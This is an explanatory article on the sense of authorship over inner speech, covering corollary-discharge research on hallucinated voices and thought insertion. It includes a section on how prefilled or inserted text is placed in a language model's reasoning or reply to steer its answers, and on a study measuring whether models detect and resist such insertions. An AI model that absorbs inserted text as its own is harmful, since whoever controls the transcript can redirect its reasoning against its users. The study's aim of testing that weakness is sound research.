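# The sense of authorship over inner speech, and whether language models recognise text they did not produce

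## What does it mean for inner speech, or a model's reasoning, to be one's own?

The sense of authorship over inner speech is the feeling, which people seldom notice, that they themselves produce the silent words in their heads. For some people this sense fails, and they hear voices when nobody is speaking or report that somebody else's thoughts have entered their minds. One leading account holds that these people produce the words themselves, but that there is a fault in the corollary discharge, a signal from the brain's motor system that carries a prediction of what an action will sound or feel like. According to *A primer on corollary discharges* (Whitford and Ford, 2026), the brain tags a sound as self-generated when the prediction matches what arrives. When the signal malfunctions, the brain can wrongly tag a person's own speech as coming from elsewhere.

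A similar question has arisen for language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A model writes its reasoning and answers into a transcript, and a developer or researcher can add text to the same transcript under the model's name. Experimenters have started to test whether models can distinguish this added text from text they produced. The results are hard to interpret without first deciding what makes words the model's own, and research on people's thoughts raises the same problem.

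### Inner speech, voices and inserted thoughts

Alderson-Day and Fernyhough (2015) define inner speech in *Inner Speech* as the experience of language without overt, audible articulation. Someone who hears the words in her head as she plans a phone call is using inner speech. Volunteers in *Inner speech in the daily lives of people with aphasia* (aphasia is a language impairment, usually caused by brain damage) gave praying, reading to oneself and singing to oneself as other examples. Feeling sad and picturing an object without having the word for it did not count.

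Alderson-Day and Fernyhough concede that their definition of inner speech is simplistic, because the experience varies so much. Some inner speech keeps the sound and turn-taking of a real conversation, while some is condensed into something like notes, in which a single word such as "interview" stands for many worries and plans. Fernyhough thinks the condensed form is the default, and that stress or a hard problem expands it.

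An auditory verbal hallucination is a voice that a person hears when nobody is speaking. For example, a man alone in his kitchen might hear a woman say that he has burnt the toast again. About three quarters of people with schizophrenia hear voices, as do some people with bipolar disorder or post-traumatic stress disorder and a minority of people with no diagnosis (Wilkinson and Alderson-Day, 2015, *Voices and Thoughts in Psychosis*). A person may hear one voice or several, familiar or unfamiliar, and the voices may command, comment, insult or encourage.

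Thought insertion is the experience of having someone else's thoughts. One patient described thoughts such as "Kill God" and said, "They come from this chap, Chris. They're his thoughts."

Clinicians usually classify an audible voice as a hallucination and a soundless one as thought insertion. *From Computation to the First-Person* cautions that this distinction may make an ambiguous experience seem more clear-cut than it is. The psychiatrist Eugen Bleuler had already described patients with "soundless voices" and "audible thoughts". Wilkinson and Alderson-Day leave three possibilities open: people may be describing one experience differently, the experiences may be variants of a single type, or they may need separate explanations.

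### Ownership and agency

Thought insertion looks close to a contradiction because the patient who credits a thought to Chris appears to be wrong about who is thinking it. If a woman says "I think it is raining", she may be wrong about the rain, but it seems she cannot be wrong about who is thinking. Wittgenstein held that the question "Are you sure that *you* are the one who thinks so?" makes no sense.

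The usual answer is that "mine" can mean two things. In *When Self-Consciousness Breaks* (2003), the philosophers Stephens and Graham separate a sense of subjectivity from a sense of agency and argue that alien thoughts and voices come from a disturbed sense of agency. Gallagher, in *Philosophical conceptions of the self* (2000), makes much the same distinction in the terms that are now standard. The sense of ownership is the sense that I am the one undergoing an experience, and the sense of agency is the sense that I am the one causing or generating it.

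Gallagher illustrates the distinction between ownership and agency with a bodily example. If someone pushes me from behind and I stumble forward, I have no doubt that the moving body is mine, but I did not start the movement, so I have a sense of ownership without a sense of agency. In ordinary action, such as reaching for a cup, the two occur together and nobody has reason to tell them apart. The same distinction lets a patient say without contradiction that a thought occurs in her mind and that she is not the one thinking it.

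One patient quoted in *I Me Mine* described looking out at a garden and having the thoughts of Eamonn Andrews, a television presenter, come into their mind: "He treats my mind like a screen". The patient still called the mind "my mind". Another patient said that her own thoughts might have the same content as the alien ones, but that the feeling was different. The second report is more telling because it suggests that a thought's content does not determine whose it seems to be.

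A missing sense of agency cannot fully explain thought insertion. Obsessive and intrusive thoughts also seem to arrive without anyone having produced them, yet people who have them do not usually report that someone else put them there. Some philosophers propose that inserted thoughts come with an added feeling of alienness. Rachel Gunn, whose work Wilkinson and Alderson-Day introduce, thinks "ownership" is too coarse a word, and that patients lose the sense that a thought fits their own experience and circumstances. The distinction between ownership and agency works better as a description of what patients report than as an explanation of why they report it.

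### How a language model writes

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a string of tokens, it computes a probability for each possible next token. A separate step, the sampler, picks one, usually with some randomness. The software adds that token to the end of the string, and the model runs again on the longer string.

Suppose the text so far is "The cat sat on the", and the model gives "mat" a probability of 60%, "sofa" 15% and "piano" 1%. The sampler picks "sofa", so the model's next input is "The cat sat on the sofa". Those words don't show that "mat" was more likely, or that a sampler rather than a person supplied "sofa".

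Hugging Face's *Getting Started with Chat Templates for Text LLMs* explains that a chat model continues a conversation made of messages, each with a role such as "user" or "assistant". The software joins these messages into one string, with special tokens marking where each role begins. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* shows that the software can then add the marker that opens an assistant message, so that what the model writes next counts as the assistant's reply. The role label marks whose turn it is, and because it is part of the input, whoever controls the input can set it.

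Many models write reasoning text, called a chain of thought, before they answer. They produce it token by token, like the rest of their output, though the format may separate it from the answer. OpenAI's gpt-oss models, for example, have a separate channel for it.

A prefill is text that someone else puts in the part of the transcript labelled as the model's own. In an example from an older Anthropic guide, *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, the user asks for Claude's favourite colour, and the developer has already begun the reply by saying that an AI has no favourite but would pick green "because". Claude then has to give a reason for the developer's choice. Developers also used prefills for routine purposes, such as starting a reply with a curly bracket to get structured data. Hugging Face's *The 4 Things Qwen-3's Chat Template Teaches Us* describes another use, in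 which an empty reasoning block at the start of the turn switches off the model's reasoning.

Researchers use prefills to see what a model does after words it might never have chosen. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, first find questions on which a model gives a stable preference, such as independent video games over blockbusters. Then they insert text arguing for blockbusters in one of three places:

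- in the reasoning, which breaks off mid-sentence so that the model must carry on from there;
- in the opening of the answer, about 25 words long and also unfinished;
- in a complete earlier answer, after which the user asks for one final choice.

They score whether the model, when asked, identifies the text as inserted (detection), and whether it departs from where the text was leading, here by returning to independent games (resistance).

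Wang and colleagues use "own" narrowly, to mean only text that the current model produced in the current interaction. Researchers call such text on-policy, and text from anywhere else off-policy. If someone pastes in a paragraph that the same model wrote last week in another conversation, it counts as off-policy, even if every word is typical of the model. Human inner speech has no close equivalent, since nobody can take a person's inner speech from yesterday and insert it into their thoughts today.

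Claude models from version 4.6 on do not accept prefilling, in which a conversation ends in an unfinished assistant message, according to Agno's *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), a software maker's release note. Wang and colleagues could still test Claude Opus 4.6 by replacing an earlier turn in the conversation. Anthropic has stricter controls on reasoning text. *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* explains that every block of reasoning carries a record of which model produced it, and that the company's servers check whether anything earlier in the conversation has changed since. This record of authorship is in the software around the model, so it does not show whether the model could identify its own reasoning without it.

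### Three senses of authorship

When someone asks whether a person or a model "knows its own words", at least three different facts could be at issue.

The first sense is production, which depends on whether the person or model actually generated the words. An experimenter who prefills a model's response knows whether the model generated that text, having typed or pasted it in. Nobody has such a record for a hallucinated voice, so researchers must rely on indirect evidence to argue that the hearer's own speech system produced it.

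Words can also be a system's own in terms of processing, if the system handles them differently *because* it produced them. A brain that responds less to the sound of its owner speaking than to a recording of the same speech would be doing this. A model that abandons an argument for blockbusters may do so because it did not write the argument, or because it favours independent games and would have objected to the argument whoever wrote it, so the model's resistance alone is not enough to show that it handles its own words differently.

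The third fact is whether the system reports that it produced the words. Such a report can be right for the wrong reason. In *Agency and Anxiety*, Gallagher and Trigg (2016) distinguish the sense of agency a person feels during an action from the judgement they make about it afterwards. That judgement may simply be based on the feeling. On Stephens and Graham's view, it can also depend on whether a thought fits the story a person tells about herself, so that she disowns a thought that is badly out of character. Wang and colleagues worry that a model may likewise answer "not me" to a villainous speech because it reasons that it would never talk like that, with no other sign of where the speech came from. They chose dull questions about games and drinks partly for this reason.

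The list has no separate entry for the felt sense of agency. People can describe this feeling, however imperfectly. Experiments on models yield outputs and sometimes internal measurements, but neither establishes that a feeling lies behind a model's answer of "me" or "not me".

### Claiming and disowning

Setting production against report gives four outcomes.

| | The system claims the words | The system disowns the words |
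|---|---|---|
| **It produced them** | Correct claiming: a woman plans a phone call in her head and takes the words as hers | False disowning: a man hears his own inner speech as a stranger's voice |
| **It did not produce them** | Absorbing: a model treats a prefill as its own text | Correct disowning: a model answers that someone else wrote the prefill |

Hearing a hallucinated voice counts as false disowning only if the inner-speech account of the voice is right. Wilkinson and Alderson-Day report that many theorists now think this account covers only some voices. Thought insertion also counts as false disowning, provided that "claims" refers to agency. The patient who complains about Eamonn Andrews does not deny that the thoughts are in his or her mind, but does deny being the one who thinks them.

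When a model fails to detect a prefill, it makes the opposite mistake and treats text it did not produce as its own. It may do this explicitly, by answering "me" when asked who wrote the text, or only in practice, by continuing from the text when nobody asks. In the second case, it makes no explicit claim that could be judged right or wrong.

People can also mistake someone else's actions for their own. Gallagher and Trigg describe an experiment in which volunteers moved a hand while watching a screen that showed either their own hand or someone else's. Healthy volunteers took the other person's hand for their own about 30% of the time. Patients with schizophrenia and a history of hallucinations or delusions of control misjudged 50–77% of cases. So people prone to disowning their own actions may also be prone to claiming other people's. The philosopher Thor Grünbaum objects that the volunteers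 were moving a hand on every trial, so their answers may reflect what they saw on the screen and be weak evidence about any sense of agency.

### Counting the mistakes

The two errors in the table, false disowning and absorbing, need separate counts. In a test of whether a model can spot inserted text, the false positive rate measures false disowning, as the share of the model's own passages that it labels "not me". The detection rate is the share of inserted passages that the model labels "not me", and the remaining share measures absorbing.

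Suppose a test has 100 passages, of which 80 are inserted and 20 are the model's own. One model answers "not me" to every passage, so it is right 80 times but has a false positive rate of 100%. A second model flags 32 of the inserted passages and none of its own, so it is right only 52 times. The first model has higher accuracy, although its answers carry no information about which passages were inserted.

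Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the success rates on the two kinds of passage:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of inserted passages labelled "not me" + share of own passages labelled "me")

The first model scores ½ × (100% + 0%) = 50%, the same as a coin toss or a model that always answers "me". The second scores ½ × (40% + 100%) = 70%. Wang and colleagues give Claude Opus 4.5 a balanced accuracy of 67.6% on altered reasoning, with no false positives, so by the same formula it caught about 35% of the insertions. A test with no self-written passages yields neither a false positive rate nor a balanced accuracy, however often the model answers "not me".

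Models with the same score can still make different errors. The second model accepts 60% of inserted passages as its own and never flags a passage it wrote. A third model that flags 90% of inserted passages, but also half of its own, gets the same 70%.

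## How does the brain mark speech, spoken or silent, as self-produced?

A person's auditory cortex responds less to her own voice while she is speaking than when she later hears a recording of the same words. According to the corollary-discharge account, the motor system sends a prediction of each speech sound in advance, and the auditory cortex responds mainly to differences between that prediction and the actual sound.

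Researchers have good evidence for such a prediction in spoken speech. Silent speech is harder to study because it makes no sound. Some psychiatrists and psychologists have argued since the 1970s that silent words come with the same prediction, and experimenters now test this by playing a sound just as someone says a syllable in their head.

### From a command to a predicted sound

Suppose a woman says "ah". Whitford and Ford describe a circuit that would work roughly like this:

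1. Areas at the front of her brain form a plan to say "ah", and motor areas send a command to her mouth, tongue and larynx.
2. A copy of the command, the efference copy, goes to other parts of the brain at the same time.
3. A process called a forward model turns the copy into a prediction of how the "ah" will sound.
4. The corollary discharge carries this prediction to the auditory areas.
5. Her muscles move, and the real "ah" reaches her ears.
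6. A comparator sets the predicted sound against the real one, and only the difference goes on for further processing.

Many researchers use "efference copy" and "corollary discharge" interchangeably. Earlier researchers thought of the signal as a literal copy of the motor command, but Whitford and Ford point out that it can leave the motor system at several stages, some before the final command. Intracranial recordings have traced the signal for speech to the ventral premotor cortex. The location of the comparator is more speculative.

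The comparison in step 6 is a subtraction:

prediction error = input − prediction

Suppose a recorded "ah" produces a response of 10, in arbitrary units, in the woman's auditory cortex. When she says "ah" herself, the forward model predicts 8 of those units, so the error is 10 − 8 = 2 and the response is weak. When she listens to the recording, she has issued no command, so there is no prediction and the error is 10 − 0 = 10. If a device changes the pitch of her voice as she speaks, so that only 3 units of the prediction match what she hears, the error is 10 − 3 = 7. Real models apply the same principle to many features at once, such as pitch and timing.

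The idea dates from 1950, when the biologists Erich von Holst and Horst Mittelstaedt turned a fly's head upside down and fixed it in place. Once the fly began to turn, it kept circling. They reasoned that when a fly turns, it normally uses a copy of the motor command to cancel the resulting movement of the image across its eyes. With the head upside down, the image moved the wrong way, so the copy added to this movement instead of cancelling it. The same year, the neurobiologist Roger Sperry reached a similar conclusion after seeing fish swim in circles when one eye was surgically inverted, and he introduced the term "corollary discharge".

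Biologists have since found such signals in many animals. In the cricket, a single nerve cell suppresses the insect's hearing while it chirps, which protects its ears from its own noise. Other corollary discharges can strengthen a response. *A History of Corollary Discharge* describes mormyrids, fish that sense their surroundings and communicate with weak electric pulses. Their corollary discharges inhibit responses during communication but enhance them when the fish is actively sensing. So a smaller response is only one possible sign that the brain has marked a sensation as self-produced.

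### Talking and listening

In people, the usual evidence comes from electroencephalography (EEG), which records small voltage changes at the scalp. The voltage dips about a tenth of a second after a sound begins. This dip, called the N1, is larger for loud sounds than for soft ones.

Judith Ford, Daniel Mathalon and their colleagues have measured the N1 while people talk and while they listen. A volunteer says "ah" over and over, and a few minutes later listens quietly to a recording of it. The N1 is smaller during talking, an effect called N1 suppression. People with schizophrenia usually show less suppression.

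Besides predicting the sound of her voice, a speaker is moving her jaw, hearing herself partly through the bones of her skull, and probably attending to different things than a listener would. A better comparison than talking with listening is to keep her talking and change what she hears. *Neurophysiological evidence of efference copies to inner speech* (Whitford, Jack and colleagues, 2017) reviews experiments in which shifting the pitch of a speaker's voice or delaying it reduces the suppression. A general damping of the auditory cortex during speech would not explain this, since the speaker makes the same movements either way.

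People pronounce a vowel slightly differently each time they say it. Niziolek, Nagarajan and Houde found that suppression was strongest for the utterances closest to a speaker's typical pronunciation. If the brain predicted the exact result of each command, it should predict an unusual vowel as accurately as a typical one. The prediction therefore seems to represent, at least in part, the sound the speaker was aiming for.

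Suppression is not universal, however. Reznik, Henkin and colleagues (2015), in *Perceived Loudness of Self-Generated Sounds Is Differentially Modified by Expected Sound Intensity*, found that people heard quiet sounds as louder when they had produced the sounds themselves. The N1 results for speech are much more consistent, but they do not support the claim that everything self-produced seems fainter.

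### Why thinking might work like speaking

In the nineteenth century, the neurologist John Hughlings Jackson described thinking as our most complex motor act. If he was right, a thought might involve something like a motor command, and the command might come with a corollary discharge.

In 1978, the psychiatrist Irwin Feinberg suggested that a failure of corollary discharge could blur the line between self and world in psychosis, for thoughts as well as movements. The psychologist Chris Frith developed the proposal in the following years. It fits well with thought echo, a symptom in which a patient hears her own thoughts spoken aloud by an external voice.

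Feinberg's and Frith's explanations depend on inner speech being enough like an action to have a corollary discharge, and some evidence suggests that it is. Inner speech activates many of the same brain areas as spoken speech, including the supplementary motor area, though usually not the primary motor cortex, which drives the muscles. People also seem to read silently in their own regional accents.

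The subtraction is harder to apply to silent speech. When the woman only thinks "ah", her ears receive nothing, so the formula gives 0 − 8 = −8, a prediction with no sound to cancel. Alderson-Day and Fernyhough therefore find it unclear where inner speech belongs in such models. It might be a faint form of spoken speech, which the brain has already dampened because it recognises the speech as its own. It might also be an abstract forward model, or the prediction itself might be what we "hear" when we talk silently.

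If the inner voice *is* the prediction, there is no separate sensation to compare it with, so it is not obvious how a failed comparison could produce hallucinated voices, as the comparator theory proposes. *A new comparator account of auditory verbal hallucinations* objects that the traditional version of the theory simply gives inner speech the same position in the motor system as actual speech.

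Jack, Le Pelley and colleagues suspect that inner speech evolved from spoken speech and kept its mechanisms, including a prediction of the sound that speech will make, even though inner speech is silent. They call this speculation.

### Testing silent syllables

A silent syllable produces no measurable N1, so researchers can't directly check whether the brain suppresses its response to the syllable. They can instead play a real sound while someone is speaking silently. If the brain predicts the sound of the silent syllable, it should respond less to a real sound that matches.

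Ford and Mathalon ran an early version of this experiment in 2004. They played people repeated sentences for 30 seconds and asked them to reproduce the sentences silently. The N1 was smaller than when people did not use inner speech. But the experiment had no condition in which the silent words differed from the audible ones, so people may just have paid less attention to the sounds while using inner speech.

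Mark Scott, then at the University of British Columbia, measured people's perception of sounds rather than their brain activity. In *Corollary Discharge Provides the Sensory Content of Inner Speech* (2013), he used the fact that one speech sound can change how people hear the next. An ambiguous syllable might sound more like "da" after one sound and "ga" after another. Scott found that this influence weakened when people imagined a speech sound matching the first one. In his thesis, *Speech imagery as corollary discharge*, he also reports that people tended to hear an external sound as the one they were imagining when the two were similar and occurred together.

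Expectation could easily explain the second finding, since someone who has "ba" in mind may hear an unclear sound as "ba". It explains the first finding less well. If imagining a sound merely made it easier to hear, the sound should have had more influence on the next syllable, but it had less.

Scott's participants may not have been using purely inner speech. According to *Does the corollary discharge provide the sensory content of inner speech?*, a preregistered replication, he tested silent speech with visible mouth movements. Such movements need real motor commands, which could have produced the corollary discharge on their own.

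Whitford, Jack and colleagues designed their 2017 experiment to avoid movement. Participants watched a green line drift across a screen towards a fixed red one. When the lines met, they said "ba" or "bi" in their heads, imagining the mouth movements without making them. At the same moment, a recording of a male voice saying "ba" or "bi" played through their headphones. In other blocks, they only listened.

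For instance, a participant silently said "ba" throughout a block while the voice said "ba" on a random half of the trials and "bi" on the rest, so she couldn't know in advance whether the voice would match.

Among the 42 people in the final analysis, the N1 was smaller when the silent and audible syllables matched, by an average of about 0.9 microvolts compared with mismatching trials and about 1 microvolt compared with just listening. Silently saying a different syllable from the one heard made no detectable difference compared with just listening. Silently saying "ba" therefore reduced the response only to an audible "ba", not to sound in general.

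The effect is small compared with the variation between people. The difference between matching and mismatching trials averaged 0.39 standard deviations, which implies that about a third of participants would show the reverse. Much of that variation may be EEG noise, but the measure is still far from reliable for any one person.

Whitford, Spencer and colleagues (2025), in *Gamma and Theta/Alpha-Band Oscillations in the Electroencephalogram*, repeated the task with 129 people and again found a smaller N1 for matching syllables. It was smaller by about 0.4 microvolts compared with mismatching trials and 0.6 compared with listening. They placed the reference electrodes differently, so the voltages are not strictly comparable with those from 2017, but the effect looks smaller in the larger sample.

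In a version where 30 people spoke the syllables softly aloud, the N1 was again smaller for matching than for mismatching syllables. But it was smallest when people just listened, which is the opposite of ordinary N1 suppression. The difference remained after the experimenters subtracted the brain activity caused by speaking.

Whitford and colleagues suggest that the speakers were predicting their own quiet voices but heard a stranger's louder voice, so even a matching syllable produced a large prediction error. In inner speech, the prediction might leave out these details of the voice. This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the result. The comparison between matching and mismatching syllables gave the same result in both experiments and is better evidence than the comparison with listening.

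### Timing and volume

When a person speaks, the brain predicts when each word will be heard as well as how it will sound. If the speaker hears her own voice late, N1 suppression shrinks or disappears. In *Inner speech is accompanied by a temporally-precise and content-specific corollary discharge*, Jack, Le Pelley and colleagues (2019) tested whether timing also matters for silent speech. They used the moving line again, but played the sound 300 milliseconds before the lines met, when they met, or 300 milliseconds afterwards, each on a random third of trials.

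In their first experiment, 39 people either listened to "ba" or said it silently at the moment the lines met. Silent speech reduced the N1 only when the sound came on time. A second experiment, with 55 people, compared matching with mismatching syllables, and the difference was again significant only for sounds that came on time.

| When the sound came | Experiment 1: silent "ba" compared with listening | Experiment 2: matching compared with mismatching syllable |
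|---|---|---|
| 300 ms early | No significant difference (p = 0.38) | No significant difference (p = 0.16) |
| On time | Smaller N1 (p = 0.012) | Smaller N1 (p = 0.021) |
| 300 ms late | No significant difference (p = 0.50) | No significant difference (p = 0.54) |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if silent speech had no effect. A high p-value does not prove that the effect is absent, so it is more useful to test directly whether the effect *changes* with timing. It did in both experiments, though the second result was barely significant (p = 0.043). Jack and colleagues call their results "unequivocal", which seems too strong for p-values this close to the usual threshold of 0.05.

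An earlier experiment by Tian and Poeppel roughly indicates how long the prediction lasts. They asked people to press a button as they produced a silent syllable, and used magnetoencephalography to record the magnetic counterpart of the N1. They found suppression when the sound came immediately or 100 milliseconds later, but not after 200 or 500 milliseconds. But pressing a button can itself suppress the response to a sound. Jack and colleagues used the moving line partly to avoid a button press at the critical moment.

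People can also imagine shouting or whispering. Berryman, Whitford and colleagues (2025), in *Do corollary discharges contain information about the volume of inner speech?*, used EEG to examine whether the prediction includes this imagined volume. People do seem able to vary it, as the brain-imaging study *Cortical activity increases in speech motor areas* found more activity in the supplementary motor area during loud inner speech than during soft. The researchers suggest that more motor activity produces a stronger corollary discharge, and so a louder inner voice. But this difference is in a motor area, where the command would begin, so it does not by itself show that the forward model passes the loudness on to the auditory areas.

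### Attention, expectation and imagined hearing

A smaller N1 for matching syllables is what the corollary-discharge account predicts, but other processes might produce it too.

Attention is a serious problem for any comparison between speaking silently and just listening, since the tasks make different demands, but much less of one when comparing matching and mismatching syllables. In the 2017 experiment, both kinds of trial came from the same blocks, with the same instructions, and participants could not tell which kind they were in until the sound began. Attention to a sound also normally makes the N1 larger, so if saying "ba" silently just drew attention to "ba", matching sounds should have produced a larger N1.

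Expectation is harder to rule out as an explanation. The philosopher Shivam Patel argued in 2022 that being told to say "ba" may lead people to expect to hear "ba", even though the voice is equally likely to say "bi". On his view, the suppression comes from this expectation, not from producing inner speech.

Whitford, Godwin and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Mechanisms Underlying the Phenomenon of Inner Speaking-Induced Suppression*, tested Patel's explanation by removing the inner speech. Before each trial, seventy people saw "ba", "bi" or "fo" on the screen and were told to remember it. As in the earlier experiments, they then watched the moving line and heard a voice say "ba" or "bi", but nobody asked them to say anything in their heads.

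The written syllable did not reduce the N1. The N1 averaged −5.2 microvolts when the voice said the written syllable, −5.0 when it said the other one, and −4.8 when the written syllable was "fo", which the voice never said. (The N1 is a dip, so a more negative number means a larger response.) The response to the matching sound was, if anything, slightly larger, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The researchers estimated the probability of a reduction at least half as large as the 2025 one. It was about 3% when they compared matching with mismatching syllables, and below 0.1% when they compared matching syllables with "fo".

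This is good evidence that reading and remembering a syllable does not produce the effect. But the 70 participants did not also do the inner-speech version, so the comparison is with other people in earlier experiments. The researchers also did not ask participants which syllable they expected to hear. Participants remembered the written syllable almost perfectly, but someone can remember "ba" without expecting to hear it.

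Someone about to say "ba" may well expect the sound more strongly than someone who has only read it, and Patel could appeal to that difference. But this stronger expectation would arise from preparing to speak, concern one particular syllable and take effect at the moment of speaking, which makes it very close to what other researchers mean by a corollary discharge. Patel and these researchers would then disagree only about whether it comes from the motor system.

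Auditory imagery could also prepare the auditory cortex without any motor command, because someone who says "ba" silently may imagine how it sounds, perhaps by recalling it from memory. Ma and Tian (2019), in *Distinct Mechanisms of Imagery Differentially Influence Speech Perception*, describe an earlier finding that imagined speaking and imagined hearing changed the brain's responses to sound in opposite directions. They take this to mean that the brain can generate an imagined sound through either the motor system or memory. If so, imagined hearing alone shouldn't produce the suppression. But the 2017 and 2019 experiments can't test this, because they had no condition in which people imagined hearing the syllable.

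*Neurophysiological evidence of motor preparation in inner speech* provides further evidence of motor involvement. It found that a slow negative drift in the EEG, which precedes voluntary actions, was larger before a silent syllable than before just listening. The drift also appeared before listening, so some of it probably reflects waiting for a sound.

*Impaired motor-to-sensory transformation mediates auditory hallucinations* reports that patients who did not hear voices responded more strongly to a syllable when they were preparing to say it but had not yet started speaking. So a prediction about a particular syllable can enlarge the response as well as reduce it, perhaps depending on when the sound arrives. The corollary-discharge account would be easier to test if it specified in advance which effect to expect.

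One research group has also produced most of the evidence from the moving-line task. Whitford and colleagues count five independent samples of healthy people that show its effects, but they or their close collaborators tested all five. Results from other groups are mixed. Ylinen and colleagues asked people to rehearse made-up words silently and found weaker brain responses to matching syllables. In one experiment, Tian and Poeppel found no difference between responses to matching and mismatching syllables. However, participants could produce the silent syllable at any point in a 2.4-second window, so it may rarely have been close enough in time to the sound.

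### Prediction and the feeling of authorship

If all these experiments hold up, when someone silently says "ba", her brain prepares for that sound at that moment, probably using parts of the system that prepares it for her own voice. It doesn't follow that this preparation makes the silent "ba" feel like hers.

In the 2017 experiment, the N1 response that shrank on matching trials was to a stranger's voice, a recording of a man saying "ba" played through headphones. If a successful prediction were enough to make a sound feel self-produced, participants should have been at least somewhat inclined to think they had made the sound. But after each trial they rated only how well they had followed the instructions, so the experiment measured the prediction but not the sense of agency.

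The brain also has other evidence about a voice in headphones, such as its pitch and the stillness of the listener's mouth. A successful prediction might contribute to a sense of agency, but this other evidence could override it. To test this, researchers would have to ask people about authorship on the same trials on which they measure the response.

Studies of ordinary actions suggest that people's experience of the sounds they cause is related to the P2, a part of the EEG signal that comes after the N1. The P2 is a rise in voltage between 150 and 200 milliseconds after a sound. *Behavioural and electrophysiological correlates of sensory attenuation* found that a reduced P2 was associated with people's impression that sounds they had caused were fainter. *Sensory Attenuation of Auditory P2 Responses* links the reduction to people's sense of control over the timing of their actions.

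In the silent-syllable experiments, however, the P2 shrinks when the syllable participants hear doesn't match the one they imagine. In 2025 Whitford and colleagues suggested that this happens because participants consciously recognise that the sound was not the one in their head. It would be strange for the same reduction to reflect a sense of having caused the sound after a button press, but recognition of a wrong syllable during inner speech. A person can also recognise that a sound is wrong without judging who produced it.

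## Are hallucinated voices inner speech that was not marked as one's own?

Suppose that the man in the kitchen, who hears a woman say he has burnt the toast again, is really talking to himself. On the corollary-discharge account, he produces the sentence silently, his brain fails to predict it properly, and so it seems to come from her. This explanation combines three claims:

1. The voice is inner speech, so the man produces the words himself.
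2. The prediction that normally comes with inner speech is abnormal in people who hear voices.
3. The abnormal prediction makes them take the words for someone else's.

Any of these could be false even if the others are true. The man might produce the words himself but misattribute them for a reason unrelated to prediction. Abnormal predictions might be common in schizophrenia but unrelated to the voices, or they might develop after years of hearing voices. Most of the evidence concerns the abnormal prediction, and much of that evidence comes from speech aloud.

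### Mistaking one's own voice

If patients predict their own speech badly, they should have trouble recognising it when it sounds slightly different. *Verbal self-monitoring and auditory verbal hallucinations in patients with schizophrenia* (Johns, Rossell and colleagues, 2001) describes an experiment in which people read adjectives aloud. As they read, they heard their own voice or someone else's, either normal or distorted, and after each word they pressed a button for "self", "other" or "unsure". The participants were ten patients with hallucinated voices and delusions, eight patients with delusions but no hallucinations, and twenty people with no psychiatric illness.

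Both patient groups made more errors than the controls when they heard their own voice distorted. Those with hallucinations were especially likely to answer "other", and made more errors when the word was an insult. The meaning of a word therefore seems to affect these judgements too, since a failure to predict sounds would not obviously make "stupid" harder to recognise as one's own speech than "tall". The patients with only delusions also made errors, which suggests that part of the difficulty has little to do with hearing voices.

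In *Misattribution of external speech in patients with hallucinations and delusions*, Allen, Johns and colleagues had participants listen to recordings of adjectives rather than speak during the test. The recordings were in the participant's own voice or another person's, and some were altered in pitch. The 15 patients with current hallucinations and delusions again mistook their own distorted voice for someone else's more often than the 13 patients without current symptoms or the 15 healthy controls. Across all the patients, this error was more common in those with more severe hallucinations but was unrelated to the severity of delusions.

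People who are only listening have given no command to speak, so a failed corollary discharge cannot cause their errors. Allen and colleagues conclude that these patients tend to attribute ambiguous sounds to an outside source, and that faulty monitoring of their own speech cannot fully explain the errors. A faulty prediction might still add to this bias. Researchers could check by testing whether the same patients make more errors while speaking than while listening.

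The original result may also be unreliable. In *Verbal self-monitoring in psychosis*, Versmissen, Janssen and colleagues gave a similar task to 41 patients, 39 healthy relatives of these or other patients, 39 people from the general population with many psychotic experiences, and 52 controls. The paper, which Johns co-wrote, is subtitled "a non-replication".

### Weaker suppression during speech

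EEG avoids the problem of biased answers because participants don't have to judge whose voice they are hearing. Researchers have fairly consistently found weaker N1 suppression in people with schizophrenia, but it is less clear whether suppression is weakest in the patients with the worst voices.

Sonnelid, Boden and colleagues (2026) note in *Corollary discharge dysfunction in auditory verbal hallucinations* that earlier studies disagree about this. They suspect that broad ratings of psychotic symptoms explain why some studies found no relationship, so they used a scale covering the frequency, loudness and location of the voices. Fourteen patients who heard voices every day and 15 healthy people said "ah" repeatedly and then listened to the recordings.

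Speaking reduced the N1 by an average of 1.4 microvolts in the healthy group and 0.1 in the patients, but people varied so much that the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.095). Among the patients, those with less suppression had more severe voices (r = −0.54, p = 0.047). But with only 14 patients, the 95% confidence interval for this correlation runs from about −0.83 to almost zero, so the study does little to settle the disagreement.

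Suppression is also an ambiguous measure, because it is the difference between the responses to a recording and to live speech, and a change in either can shrink it. In *Impaired Speaking-Induced Suppression Predicts Degraded Agency and Hallucination Severity in Schizophrenia*, Tan, Jia and colleagues (2025) used magnetoencephalography to compare 30 patients with 30 healthy people, though two from each group missed the scan. The patients showed 0.87 standard deviations less suppression in the left auditory cortex because they responded less than healthy people to the recordings. Their responses while speaking were normal.

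For example, suppose a healthy woman's response is 10 units when she hears a recording and 6 when she speaks, so her suppression is 4. A patient's responses are 7 and 6, so his suppression is only 1, although both respond equally to their own live speech.

Tan and colleagues attribute the result to faulty predictions. This is hard to reconcile with the usual account, in which a command to speak produces the prediction, because people don't give that command while listening to a recording. An unusually weak response to outside sounds could produce the same result even if the corollary discharge worked normally.

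They also tested whether people could remember which words were their own. Participants completed sentences such as "The stove provided the ..." themselves or read out an ending the experimenter had supplied, and later had to say who came up with each ending. The patients were worse at recognising both their own endings and the experimenter's. Patients with less suppression had more severe hallucinations (r = −0.38) and were worse at recognising the experimenter's words.

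Tan and colleagues report no such link for the words patients had come up with themselves. But the theory would predict a link there, because a person who mistakes inner speech for a voice is making an error about her own words. A memory test is also an indirect measure of what happens during speech. The review *Auditory verbal hallucinations as atypical inner speech monitoring* distinguishes monitoring an action as it happens from telling internal events apart from external ones, an ability researchers often test through memory.

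### Silent syllables in people who hear voices

The experiments described so far used speech aloud, but the theory is about silent speech. In an early attempt to test it, Ford and Mathalon asked patients and healthy people to say things like "That was really stupid" in their heads while sounds played. The N1 shrank in healthy people but not in patients. However, the silent words were not timed to the sounds, and there was no condition in which the two mismatched, so the patients might have just paid attention differently.

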